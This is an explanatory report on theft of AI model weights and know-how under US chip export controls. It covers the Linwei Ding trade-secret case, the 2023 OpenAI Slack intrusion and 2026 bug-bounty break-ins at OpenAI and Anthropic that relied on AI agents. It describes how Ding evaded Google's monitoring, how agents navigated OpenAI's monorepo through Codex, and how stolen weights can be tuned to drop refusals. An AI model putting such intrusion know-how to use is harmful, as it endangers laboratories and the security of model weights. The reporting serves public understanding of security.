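# Theft of AI model weights and know-how by state-linked actors, and its use against chip export controls

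## What can be taken from an AI laboratory, and why chip controls raise its value

The theft of AI models and know-how is a kind of industrial espionage against the companies and research groups that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. Some thieves want the finished model, and others want the knowledge of how to make one. Governments have long been interested in other countries' industrial secrets, and they gained another motive to steal AI secrets in October 2022, when the United States began to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China. A developer that cannot buy enough chips can make up part of the shortfall with a model that somebody else has trained, or with methods that get more out of the chips it has. How much it can make up depends on what was stolen.

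### How a laboratory makes a model

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers, called model weights. Before training, the weights are random and the model produces gibberish.

Engineers first gather data, mostly text and computer code, and put much effort into removing poor material and choosing the right mixture. In the training run, thousands of specialised chips, linked into a cluster that works as one machine, process the data in batches. For each batch, the model predicts what comes next, and the software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Anyone who has the final weights can run the model without repeating this work.

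Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real run. At that rate, two thousand H100s would take about 87 days to train the model.

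If the laboratory finds a way to reach the same result with half the operations, its 2,000 chips do the work of 4,000. This doubles its effective compute, though its physical computing power stays the same. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Algorithmic know-how means the unpublished methods, code and experimental results that bring such gains.

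The main training run produces a model that can continue a text but follows instructions badly, so engineers tune it further using sample answers, people's ratings of its output, and problems whose solutions a program can check. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from this later work, although more computing power in the initial training still helps.

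Running a finished model to produce answers is called inference, and every use takes computing power. Inference now takes more of it because developers let models generate intermediate steps before the final answer. Bengio and colleagues credit this technique with particularly large gains on hard problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. A thief with few chips can still run such a model, but only for a small number of users or with fewer intermediate steps.

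### What there is to take

Each stage leaves something worth copying, and the things differ mainly in what the taker still has to supply.

| Asset | Where it arises | What the taker gains | What the taker still needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | Training run and later tuning | A finished model | Chips for inference |
| Code and methods | Every stage | Better models from the same chips | Chips, data and engineers for a training run of its own |
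| Chip and cluster designs | Building the data centre | More useful work per chip, or a head start on home-made hardware | Factories or suppliers, and time |
| Internal discussion | Every stage | Knowledge of plans and of failed experiments | People able to act on it, and everything else |
| The model's answers | Inference | Training examples from a stronger model | A model to train on them, and chips to do it |

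A model's weights are the most complete thing a thief can take from an AI laboratory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Whoever holds the weights can keep tuning the model and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. But a thief can learn little from the weights about how the laboratory produced them, and they become outdated once the laboratory releases a better model.

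Know-how keeps its value for longer because a better training recipe also improves the next model. It may fit into a few pages or an engineer's memory, which makes it hard to guard and its theft hard to prove. Engineers who change employers can legally take their general skills with them, and only some of what they know is a trade secret. Internal discussion can also be useful to a rival, though it looks like the least valuable of the five assets. A developer who learns that a competitor spent three months on an idea and then dropped it can avoid repeating that work.

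Nobody has to break in to get a model's answers, because the laboratory sells them. Training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation, and companies routinely do this with their own models. Distilling a competitor's model often breaches the terms of use, and people disagree about whether to call it theft. Anyone who takes the other assets is either an insider, whose job or contract gave them access, or an intruder, who must get into the laboratory's systems and then move the data out (exfiltration).

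### The chip controls in December 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, released the first chip rule on 7 October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) amended it a year later. A supplier needs a licence to send China any data-centre chip above a set level of performance. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), the amendment added a limit on performance density, so that buyers could not get round the first limit by combining many smaller chips. It also extended the licence requirement to companies with headquarters in China wherever they operate. BIS reviews most such applications under a presumption of denial, which means it refuses unless the applicant persuades it otherwise.

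The rules measure chips in total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second at its peak, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. A multiplication with an addition counts as two operations. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800 (990 × 16). The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists 15,832 TPP for both the H100 and the H200, a later version with more memory, and 36,000 for Nvidia's newer B200.

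The H200 is the exception to the general refusal. Since 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has decided case by case on exports to China of chips below 21,000 TPP and below a limit on memory bandwidth (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The H200 qualifies easily, while AMD's MI325X qualifies narrowly at 20,919 TPP. The exporter must certify that the exports will not delay American customers' orders and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to users in the United States. The Chinese recipient must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave. The presumption of denial still applies to faster chips, and to the H200 when a Chinese company wants it for a site in a third country.

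Far fewer chips have reached mainland China than this would allow. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries in August and added that most of each buyer's allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing restricted imports because it wants Chinese companies to use domestic processors. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter, according to Reuters reporting in *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026). On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, but did not elaborate on the reason (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling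 AI chips to China despite US approval*). The Chinese government's restrictions therefore account for part of any chip shortage among Chinese developers in December 2026.

For a long time, renting chips was the easier way to get computing power. A company in China could pay for time on chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that such a service fell outside the export regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user. The remote-access rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), changed that for large customers. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)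 says the rule is meant to stop anyone circumventing existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries".

Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, more than 12 million TPP in total to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will presume that the supplier knows this if the data centre declines to give enough information about its customers. Linked data centres count as one. National Law Review converts the threshold into 758 H100s. A cluster of that size would take about seven and a half months to perform the 6 × 10²⁴ operations of the training run described earlier, so the rule leaves room for modest training and a fair amount of inference. Centres that already served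 such companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence.

National Law Review concludes that the rule does not cover computing rented from data centres inside the United States, whose chips have never left the country. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes an exemption for systems that only recommend products or content to consumers. BIS maintains that its older rule already required a licence when a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power, though Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's assertions about past deployments contestable. The same BIS document deleted an export control on model weights that the government had already said it would not enforce.

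Buyers also get round the controls in other ways, mainly by smuggling chips through permitted countries, which officials call diversion. The November rule therefore also requires licences for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Johnson also cites reports of chip deals worth $12 billion between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and of suspicions that some of the chips went on to China. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its Entity List, which bars them from buying controlled American technology without a licence that the government will normally refuse. The department cited concern about diversion, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves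 potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. For such a listing, it needs reasonable cause to believe that a company poses a significant risk, but does not have to prove in court that any chips reached China. The US government is also investigating whether a former Megaspeed executive, who had a relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, aided Chinese intelligence and helped to smuggle chips. Beijing has denied trying to spy on Huang, The Straits Times reports. President Trump, who pressed for Huang's return after Huang resigned, has said that there is no national security problem, according to *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China's chip access* (2026).

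### Links to a state

Export controls can apply to a company because it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, regardless of who directs the company. An accusation of state-linked theft needs more than that, and the word "linked" covers very different relationships with the state.

The closest link to a state is direction, in which an intelligence officer or ministry sets the task. Evidence of it would be instructions or contacts. Payment is a looser link. A government may offer a salary, a grant or start-up money to people who bring home useful technology, without telling anyone to steal it, and a recipient may well steal in order to qualify. Under tolerance, officials know of the theft and let it go on. This is hard to show from outside, because inaction leaves few traces and may equally come from ignorance. A state may also merely benefit, as when a private company steals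 for its own profit and the country's industry gains. Benefit alone does not make an actor state-linked, because the term would then cover every theft by a Chinese company, whether or not the state played any part.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, so officials could demand stolen material from a company. The law is not evidence that they did so in a given case, although some commentators cite it as a shortcut to establishing state involvement.

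The strength of the evidence against an actor is separate from how closely that actor is linked to a government. A press allegation, a criminal charge and a conviction differ in how much they prove, and even a conviction for taking trade secrets may not establish what role, if any, a government played. Attribution, the judgment of who carried out an intrusion, often comes from security companies or intelligence agencies that state a degree of confidence but never have to defend it before a jury.

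### Scarce chips and the value of theft

Under the controls, a developer short of chips seems likely to gain more from theft than one with plenty. A laboratory that can buy chips freely will value a stolen method at about what the equivalent extra chips would have cost. Where no supplier may legally sell the chips, their price no longer limits the method's value, and the method is worth whatever the missing computing power would have been worth.

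The claim that chip controls raise the value of theft seems strong for weights. Suppose a model takes two million chip-days to train, and one developer has 20,000 chips while another has 2,000. The larger developer could train the model in 100 days, but the smaller one would need 1,000, by which time few people would want it. Stealing the weights would save the larger developer 100 days of training and give the smaller one a model it could not have trained while people still wanted it.

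It is much less clear whether chip controls raise the value of stolen know-how. A method that halves the operations needed is equivalent to 20,000 extra chips for the larger developer and 2,000 for the smaller one, because the gain scales with the hardware each already has. The method can still matter more to the smaller developer if its rival can order more chips and it cannot, or if the rival already has the method and the theft only closes the gap. Some methods also help only on very large clusters, which a developer under export controls may not have.

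The need for chips to run a model (inference) also weakens the claim that chip controls make stolen weights more valuable. A thief with 2,000 chips could run a stolen model for a research team or an intelligence agency, but hardly for a hundred million customers. The thief could also usually use an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so a stolen model is valuable only to the extent that it is better than the best open-weight model, and only for as long as it stays better.

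## The Google engineer who copied supercomputer designs

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers and tried to build a business in China on the same technology. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco found him guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the crime will benefit a foreign government. In August the judge overturned the seven espionage convictions because the prosecution had not proved the link to the Chinese state. The theft convictions stand, and Ding is appealing.

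### Two undisclosed jobs

Ding, a Chinese national, moved to California in 2010 for a master's degree and worked for two chip companies before joining Google. He started there on 13 May 2019, according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). He wrote software that made GPUs, the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells, run efficiently in Google's data centres. The work gave him access to confidential documents about the data centres' hardware and software.

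The Wire China, which reconstructed the case from the trial evidence, reports that a recruiter put Ding in touch with six Chinese companies in 2021 and early 2022, with little success. One of them, Meituan, thought he had too little experience with GPU development. In April 2022 the recruiter introduced him to Yuan Ye, chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a young company that then worked on data privacy. The two men spoke in May. On 21 May Ding uploaded a first batch of 129 files to a personal account.

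In June 2022, Rongshu offered Ding the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and shares. That August, Yuan asked him to tell Rongshu's engineers about Google's internal document library and whether any of it was confidential. Ding answered that the documents were confidential, but that a person's knowledge no longer was once they had left the job. People can generally take their skills to a new employer, but Ding still worked at Google and had been copying its documents for three months. He kept uploading files until 2 May 2023, according to the indictment.

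Ding was in China from 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023 and met investors for Rongshu. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, he and Yuan drew up a plan for a supercomputer to train large language models. They preferred to use Nvidia's A100 or H100 chips, which by then could not be sold to China without an American licence. Several large Chinese funds declined to invest, and Ding resigned from Rongshu in late April.

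The indictment alleges that Ding had founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology and was acting as its chief executive by 30 May 2023, although The Wire China dates its incorporation to October. Zhisuan proposed to develop a cluster management system, the software that divides work among a supercomputer's chips. Ding applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator. Prosecutors told the jury that he named a Google vice-president as a referee, gave an email address he had created himself, and downloaded a voice changer the day before the reference call. It is unclear whether the call took place. MiraclePlus accepted Zhisuan in return for 7 per cent of the company, and Ding presented it to investors in Beijing on 24 November. Five days later he circulated a company document that mentioned experience with Google's "ten-thousand-card" platform (a card is a board carrying an AI chip) and added that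 "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

Ding told Google about neither company.

### What the files covered

Press accounts differ on how much Ding took, partly because the prosecution's figures grew. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* of 5 March 2024 charged him with four thefts and put the total at more than 500 files. The superseding indictment of 4 February 2025 raised it to more than 1,000. By the trial, the figure was 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors claimed that 105 of these documents, with about 2,400 pages, contained trade secrets.

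They sorted the secrets into seven categories. Three concern the tensor processing unit (TPU), an AI chip that Google designs for its own data centres: the chip's inner workings, the machines and systems built from it, and the software that manages them. Two cover the machines and software Google uses to link GPUs into large systems. The last two describe a custom network card and the software that runs on it.

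The files describe the computing systems used to train models such as Gemini, Google's language model. They don't include model weights or a training recipe, so nobody could use them to run Gemini or to learn how Google chose its training data.

That machinery determines how much work a developer gets out of its chips. In a training run, each chip processes its share of a batch and must then exchange results with the others before the next step can begin. A slow connection or a failed chip can hold up thousands of other chips. Such delays are one reason chips fall far short of their peak speed in a real run. Faster links and better scheduling reduce the waiting, so a developer short of chips can do more with those it has. This matters even more with Chinese processors, because they are weaker and more of them must work together to match a given cluster of Nvidia chips.

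It is less certain whether Google's documents would have brought such a gain. Anyone who wanted to copy the TPU would still need a factory able to make it, and Google wrote the accompanying software for its own hardware. According to the recruiter, one company that interviewed Ding worried that Google's engineers might not adapt well elsewhere because Google built so much of its infrastructure itself. The GPU files were probably easier to use, since Chinese developers also run Nvidia chips. Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defence, testified that he found it "very implausible" that someone could replicate the system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents. Even if he is right, the files may still be valuable, because a competent team could use them to choose between designs without copying any of them whole.

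### Why Google missed the copying

Ding had permission to read most of what he copied, so his reading looked like ordinary work. He pasted text and screenshots into a notes application on his Google laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Matt Linton, of Google's security team, testified that this removed the details, such as authors' names and the original folder, that Google's monitoring software used to recognise sensitive material. The software also tracked about six million uploads and downloads a day across the company.

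Google kept a record of the uploads but had no reason to examine Ding's in particular, and nobody did for more than a year and a half.

In early December 2023 Ding, who was in China again, uploaded another 66 files, and this time Google's system detected the upload. Some of the files contained information about Google employees, so the security team suspected that he was about to change jobs and take colleagues with him. An investigator questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding said he had no plans to leave and signed a statement that he had deleted all copies of Google's information. The investigator closed the case without discovering the earlier uploads.

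Another safeguard failed in the same week. The indictment describes an alarm for cases where an employee's door badge and network connection show different locations. At Ding's request, an intern scanned his badge at his California office on 4, 6 and 8 December, while Ding was in China. Google did not flag the discrepancy, according to The Wire China. The intern told the court that employees often swiped badges for one another after Google required them to return to the office.

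On or about 29 December, an outsider whose identity has not become public told Google about the presentation in Beijing. Google suspended Ding's access, searched his network history and found the uploads. By then he had resigned, downloaded the stolen files to his own computer and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024. The FBI searched his home the day before the flight. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, called Google's work against insider threats "horrific". It is hard to disagree, because if the tip had arrived ten days later, Ding would probably have been out of reach of American courts, with the files in his possession.

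### Economic espionage and trade-secret theft

Prosecutors charged Ding with two kinds of crime, both created by the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Each requires a trade secret, which is information that is valuable because others do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The crimes differ in whom the thief intends to benefit.

| | Theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. 1832) | Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. 1831) |
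| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is to benefit | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, or a body or agent of one |
| Kind of benefit | Economic | Any, including strategic or reputational |
| State of mind | Intends that benefit, and knows or intends that the theft will injure the owner | Intends or knows that the theft will benefit the foreign government |
| Maximum penalty per count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |
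| Jury's verdict on Ding | Guilty on seven counts | Guilty on seven counts |
| After the judge's rulings | Seven convictions stand | Acquitted on all seven |

The first indictment charged only theft. The superseding indictment added economic espionage, with one count of each crime for each category of secrets. Before the trial, Ding asked the court to dismiss the espionage counts, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored the theft and that he had disclosed nothing to one. Judge Vince Chhabria refused, holding that the statute requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure (Courthouse News, *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets*, 2025). A person can therefore commit economic espionage without dealing with a foreign official, and a conviction does not prove that a state directed the theft.

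Chhabria, however, required prosecutors to prove that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. A benefit to China as a country, or to Ding's own finances, would not be enough. Chhabria already thought it "dubious" that Ding had meant to help the government rather than to profit from an opportunity it offered. At a hearing that April, he had also said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case over a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

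### The evidence for a state link

Most of the prosecutors' evidence linking Ding to the Chinese state came from the last months of 2023. In November he circulated a presentation that quoted Chinese government policy on AI and cited a 2017 plan by the State Council, China's central executive, that called for more high-performance computing. He discussed a 10 million yuan investment with Lingang Group, a state-owned enterprise in Shanghai, and met officials of a government-sponsored technology zone in Chongqing. He listed Sugon, a state-owned maker of supercomputers, as a prospective customer. According to an internal memo of 14 December, Zhisuan intended to sell its services to government agencies and universities. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* reports that the jury also heard evidence that Ding meant to help two state-controlled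 entities develop an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

He also applied to a talent programme in Shanghai. Chinese authorities use such programmes to offer salaries, research funds, laboratory space or other support to people who do research and development abroad if they bring their knowledge to China. Applying is not a crime, and many applicants have only their own skills to offer, but American investigators treat the programmes as a warning sign because they reward people for bringing technology home regardless of where it came from. Prosecutors also pointed to talent programmes in the case of Gong Chenguang, an engineer sentenced to 46 months for stealing missile-detection secrets, according to California Insider's *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI infrastructure secrets for Chinese ventures*.

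Ding applied to the programme of Shanghai's Xuhui district around December 2023. In his application, he promised to help give China "computing power infrastructure capabilities that are on par with the international level". The application is good evidence that he wanted government support for Zhisuan, but it only weakly explains the theft, because he had finished the main copying seven months earlier. Accounts of the trial mention no payment from the programme and no official who asked him for Google's files.

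The defence argued that Ding had taken notes for his own career and had then started a company, as many Silicon Valley engineers do, and that the prosecution had shown no connection between the two. His lawyer Lora Krsulich told the jury that being a bad employee "is not a crime". Prosecutor Casey Boome agreed that it was legal to want to help China succeed, but said Ding broke the law by taking technology that was not his, building a business on it and offering to help a foreign government build the same thing. The jury convicted him on all counts after about three hours.

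After the trial, the dispute was about timing. The theft counts covered June 2022 to April 2023, but Ding's dealings with state bodies came in autumn 2023. Prosecutors said a jury could infer from his conduct that autumn that he had planned the dealings all along, perhaps from May 2022. They also argued that he stole the secrets again in December 2023, when he downloaded them to his own computer while courting state-owned partners. Chhabria called the inference "too great a leap" and could not see how moving files that Ding had already stolen could count as theft, Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* reports. He added in June that prosecutors had never presented the download to the jury as a theft.

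On 29 June the judge refused to acquit Ding of the thefts or order a new trial on them. On 20 August he acquitted Ding of economic espionage. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were "affiliated with the government", or that Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone in the government. The evidence suggested only that late in 2023 Ding had formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

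Ding sought the Chinese state as a customer and investor and applied for its money, but nobody has shown that it directed or paid for the theft. There is also no good evidence that officials tolerated it. His contacts at state-owned companies may have heard him boast of his experience with Google's platform, but that would not have told them he had stolen its designs. The proof was firmer in the case of Xu Jiaqiang, who stole source code from an American employer. He pleaded guilty to economic espionage intended to benefit a particular state body, China's National Health and Family Planning Commission, and received five years in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced for Economic Espionage and Theft of a Trade Secret*.

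### The sentence, the appeal and the sanctions

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the standard range was zero to six months, and the judge went above it because he thought it did not reflect the seriousness of Ding's actions. The sentence is shorter than the 18 months that another judge gave Anthony Levandowski, who took self-driving-car secrets from Google and had no link to a foreign state.

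In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's business network, when he was already appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The list includes five Chinese entities, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). The department did not have to convince a jury that the Chinese government had any part in the theft, so the sanctions add little evidence of the link that the court found unproven.

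### Whether anyone in China used the designs

No public evidence shows that anyone in China built anything from the files. Prosecutors offered no proof that Ding forwarded the alleged trade secrets to anyone, or that he opened the notes after uploading them. Besides Ding, Zhisuan had two full-time employees and one part-time, and it was still looking for money and customers when he presented it in Beijing. A company of that size could not have built a cluster of ten thousand chips in the few weeks left before the FBI seized his devices.

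Ding may still have passed on some know-how. MiraclePlus asked for a product demonstration, and prosecutors said the video Ding supplied showed him explaining technology Google had built. Activity logs recorded an executive at the incubator viewing it. Yuan had also asked Ding to brief Rongshu's engineers on Google's internal library, and Ding replied that it would be better to talk about it when he got back. He then spent almost five months in China while he was copying the files, but it is not publicly known whether he gave the briefing.

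## The 2023 break-in at OpenAI and later tests of laboratories' internal security

Unlike Ding, who stole from inside Google, the person who broke into OpenAI's messaging system in early 2023 was an outsider. The intruder took details of the company's technology from employees' conversations. No public evidence links the intruder to a government, but the break-in intensified an argument inside OpenAI about whether Chinese spies could do the same. In 2026, two small groups of security researchers got into internal systems at OpenAI and Anthropic within days.

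### What the intruder read

At a company meeting in April 2023, OpenAI's executives told staff about the break-in. The New York Times made it public in July 2024, in a report that The Star republished as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Two people familiar with the incident told the newspaper that the intruder had taken details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies, but had not got into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

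Reuters reported in The Indian Express in November 2026 that the stolen details concerned GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI says the intruder reached only channels open to all employees on Slack, a workplace chat service. If so, the intruder probably missed the most closely held discussions, but what every employee could read was still secret outside the company. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, hardware and training method. It is not publicly known how much of this the intruder found.

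The Times's sources said the executives did not make the break-in public because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives also believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the incident a threat to national security. They did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

The first reason covers only harm to other people, and the loss here was OpenAI's own know-how. The second is an attribution that OpenAI made by itself. The FBI can compel internet companies to hand over records and can compare an intrusion with foreign operations it already knows about, and OpenAI could do neither. The executives may well have been right about the intruder, but "no known ties" describes only what they knew, and nobody outside the company seems to have checked their conclusion.

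### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that employees had raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. The employees argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

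The best-known warning came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on preventing future AI systems from causing serious harm. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", presumably meaning that if Chinese spies could read OpenAI's research, China would benefit from it without doing the work. After the break-in he sent the memo to some board members. In it he argued that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. Neither Reuters nor the Times reports that the memo contained evidence of an infiltration.

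OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in spring 2024. He says the company claimed to be firing him for leaking other information, but that its real motive was political. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of the claims he had made about its work since leaving. His claims include an estimate of how much computing power the company's secrets are worth.

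The two sides agree on the reason OpenAI gave for the dismissal but disagree about whether it was the true one, and the public evidence does not settle the question. The answer would have little bearing on whether the memo was right, because a company with weak security can still have a sound reason to dismiss the person who complained about it.

### Why messages and shared code hold so much know-how

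A laboratory's finished training code shows which methods it uses but reveals much less about why engineers chose them or what else they tried and abandoned. Employees discuss those things in messages and working documents.

Suppose a laboratory tests 40 changes to its training method, uses 20,000 chip-hours on each test and keeps four of the changes. A thief who takes the code gets those four, and one who also reads the discussion can skip the other 36. If the thief's own engineers would otherwise have tried the same ideas, skipping them saves 36 × 20,000 = 720,000 chip-hours, or 15 days on 2,000 chips. In practice the saving is likely to be smaller, since an idea that failed in one model may work in another.

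This kind of knowledge is also easier for another company to use than Ding's files on Google's own chips. A remark that a certain mixture of data made a model worse at mathematics is useful to anyone training a similar model, on any chips. But messages are scattered, full of abbreviations, and written for readers who already know the project. An outsider who read a few channels in 2023 may have learned rather little.

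OpenAI kept most of its code in a monorepo, a single store for many projects. A monorepo lets engineers find and reuse their colleagues' work, and a change in one program can reach all the others at once. The five people told Reuters that this arrangement also let anyone at OpenAI with access to the code see the details of many projects unrelated to their own jobs. They said that OpenAI had in the past kept much of its research documentation on Slack and on GitHub, a service that stores code.

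Sources differ on how much a thief could learn from the monorepo. According to Zhang (张) in *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, the Wall Street Journal reported that it holds the core of OpenAI's algorithmic know-how but no model weights. OpenAI told Reuters that the monorepo lacks critical details of its models and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. Both accounts may be true, since a method can save a great deal of computing without being among a company's most closely guarded secrets.

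On GitHub, permission to read applies to a whole repository (Plumb 2026, *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*). A company can require approval from a project's owners for any change to their folder, but it can't hide that folder from people who can read the rest of the repository. To hide the code, it has to move it to a separate repository.

For years the monorepo's size gave it some protection, and Reuters reports that its density and complexity may have deterred some would-be attackers. An outsider would have had to spend a long time working out which files mattered, or copy everything and risk setting off an alarm. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, remove much of that difficulty. An agent can open a file, follow its references to others, summarise what each one does and pick out the few relevant to a question. Erik Avakian, a former chief information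 security officer for Pennsylvania, told Plumb that agents can navigate code much faster than a human attacker.

In October 2026, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with planting a recording device. They said the engineer had used an AI tool meant for staff to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

### Hacktron at OpenAI

In July 2026 three researchers from Hacktron AI, a small security company, broke into OpenAI under its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. They first exploited a flaw in the software that runs OpenAI's public forum. A second flaw, in the way OpenAI's services recognise users, then let them take over the ChatGPT accounts of several employees. One of these accounts was connected to OpenAI's monorepo, a shared code repository, through its coding agent, Codex. The break-in took less than 72 hours. The researchers used Anthropic's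 model, Claude, for much of the work and spent less than $3,000 on AI, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026).

To prove that they had got in, the researchers proposed a harmless change to a document in the monorepo. Plumb writes that they did not read the source code, but Zhang relays the Journal's report that they opened some files and stopped when they realised the contents might be sensitive. OpenAI said its review had found only "limited" reading of code changes and of information about its private repositories. The researchers believed they could also have got into Slack and employees' email, but they did not test this.

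About 14 hours after the first report, OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed its part of the problem. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, initially wrote to the researchers that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the team $6,500. The company has since thanked Hacktron and says it has taken steps to make similar attacks less likely.

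One of the three, Mohan Pedhapati, was more surprised that OpenAI depended on other companies' software. "Why are you using Slack to build your nuclear Manhattan projects?" he asked.

### Cathedral at Anthropic

Anthropic also relied on other companies' software, which Cathedral Systems used to get in. Cathedral, a start-up founded by former members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, tested Anthropic under the laboratory's bounty programme. Its researchers spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's software directly and failed. They then directed AI agents at the third-party programs Anthropic uses for sales and administration. The agents found a way in after less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

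Cathedral reported its findings in early October 2026, and the Washington Post published them later that month. According to Inc. Russia's account of the Post article, the researchers had accessed meeting transcripts, salary information, job offers and Slack messages in which employees discussed the company's most advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said the researchers had not reached customers' conversations with Claude or the company's source code or model weights. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It then switched off the affected services until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws. UA.News' *Cathedral accessed Anthropic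 data in under 12 hours* adds that Anthropic informed federal officials, which OpenAI had not done in 2023.

The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral answers that it kept its access to data to a minimum. Cathedral has a commercial interest in alarming people because it sells cyber security to the American government and to companies, and investors value it at $1.4 billion. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, who had less at stake, reviewed the findings at the Post's request. He judged them serious and thought Anthropic could have done much better.

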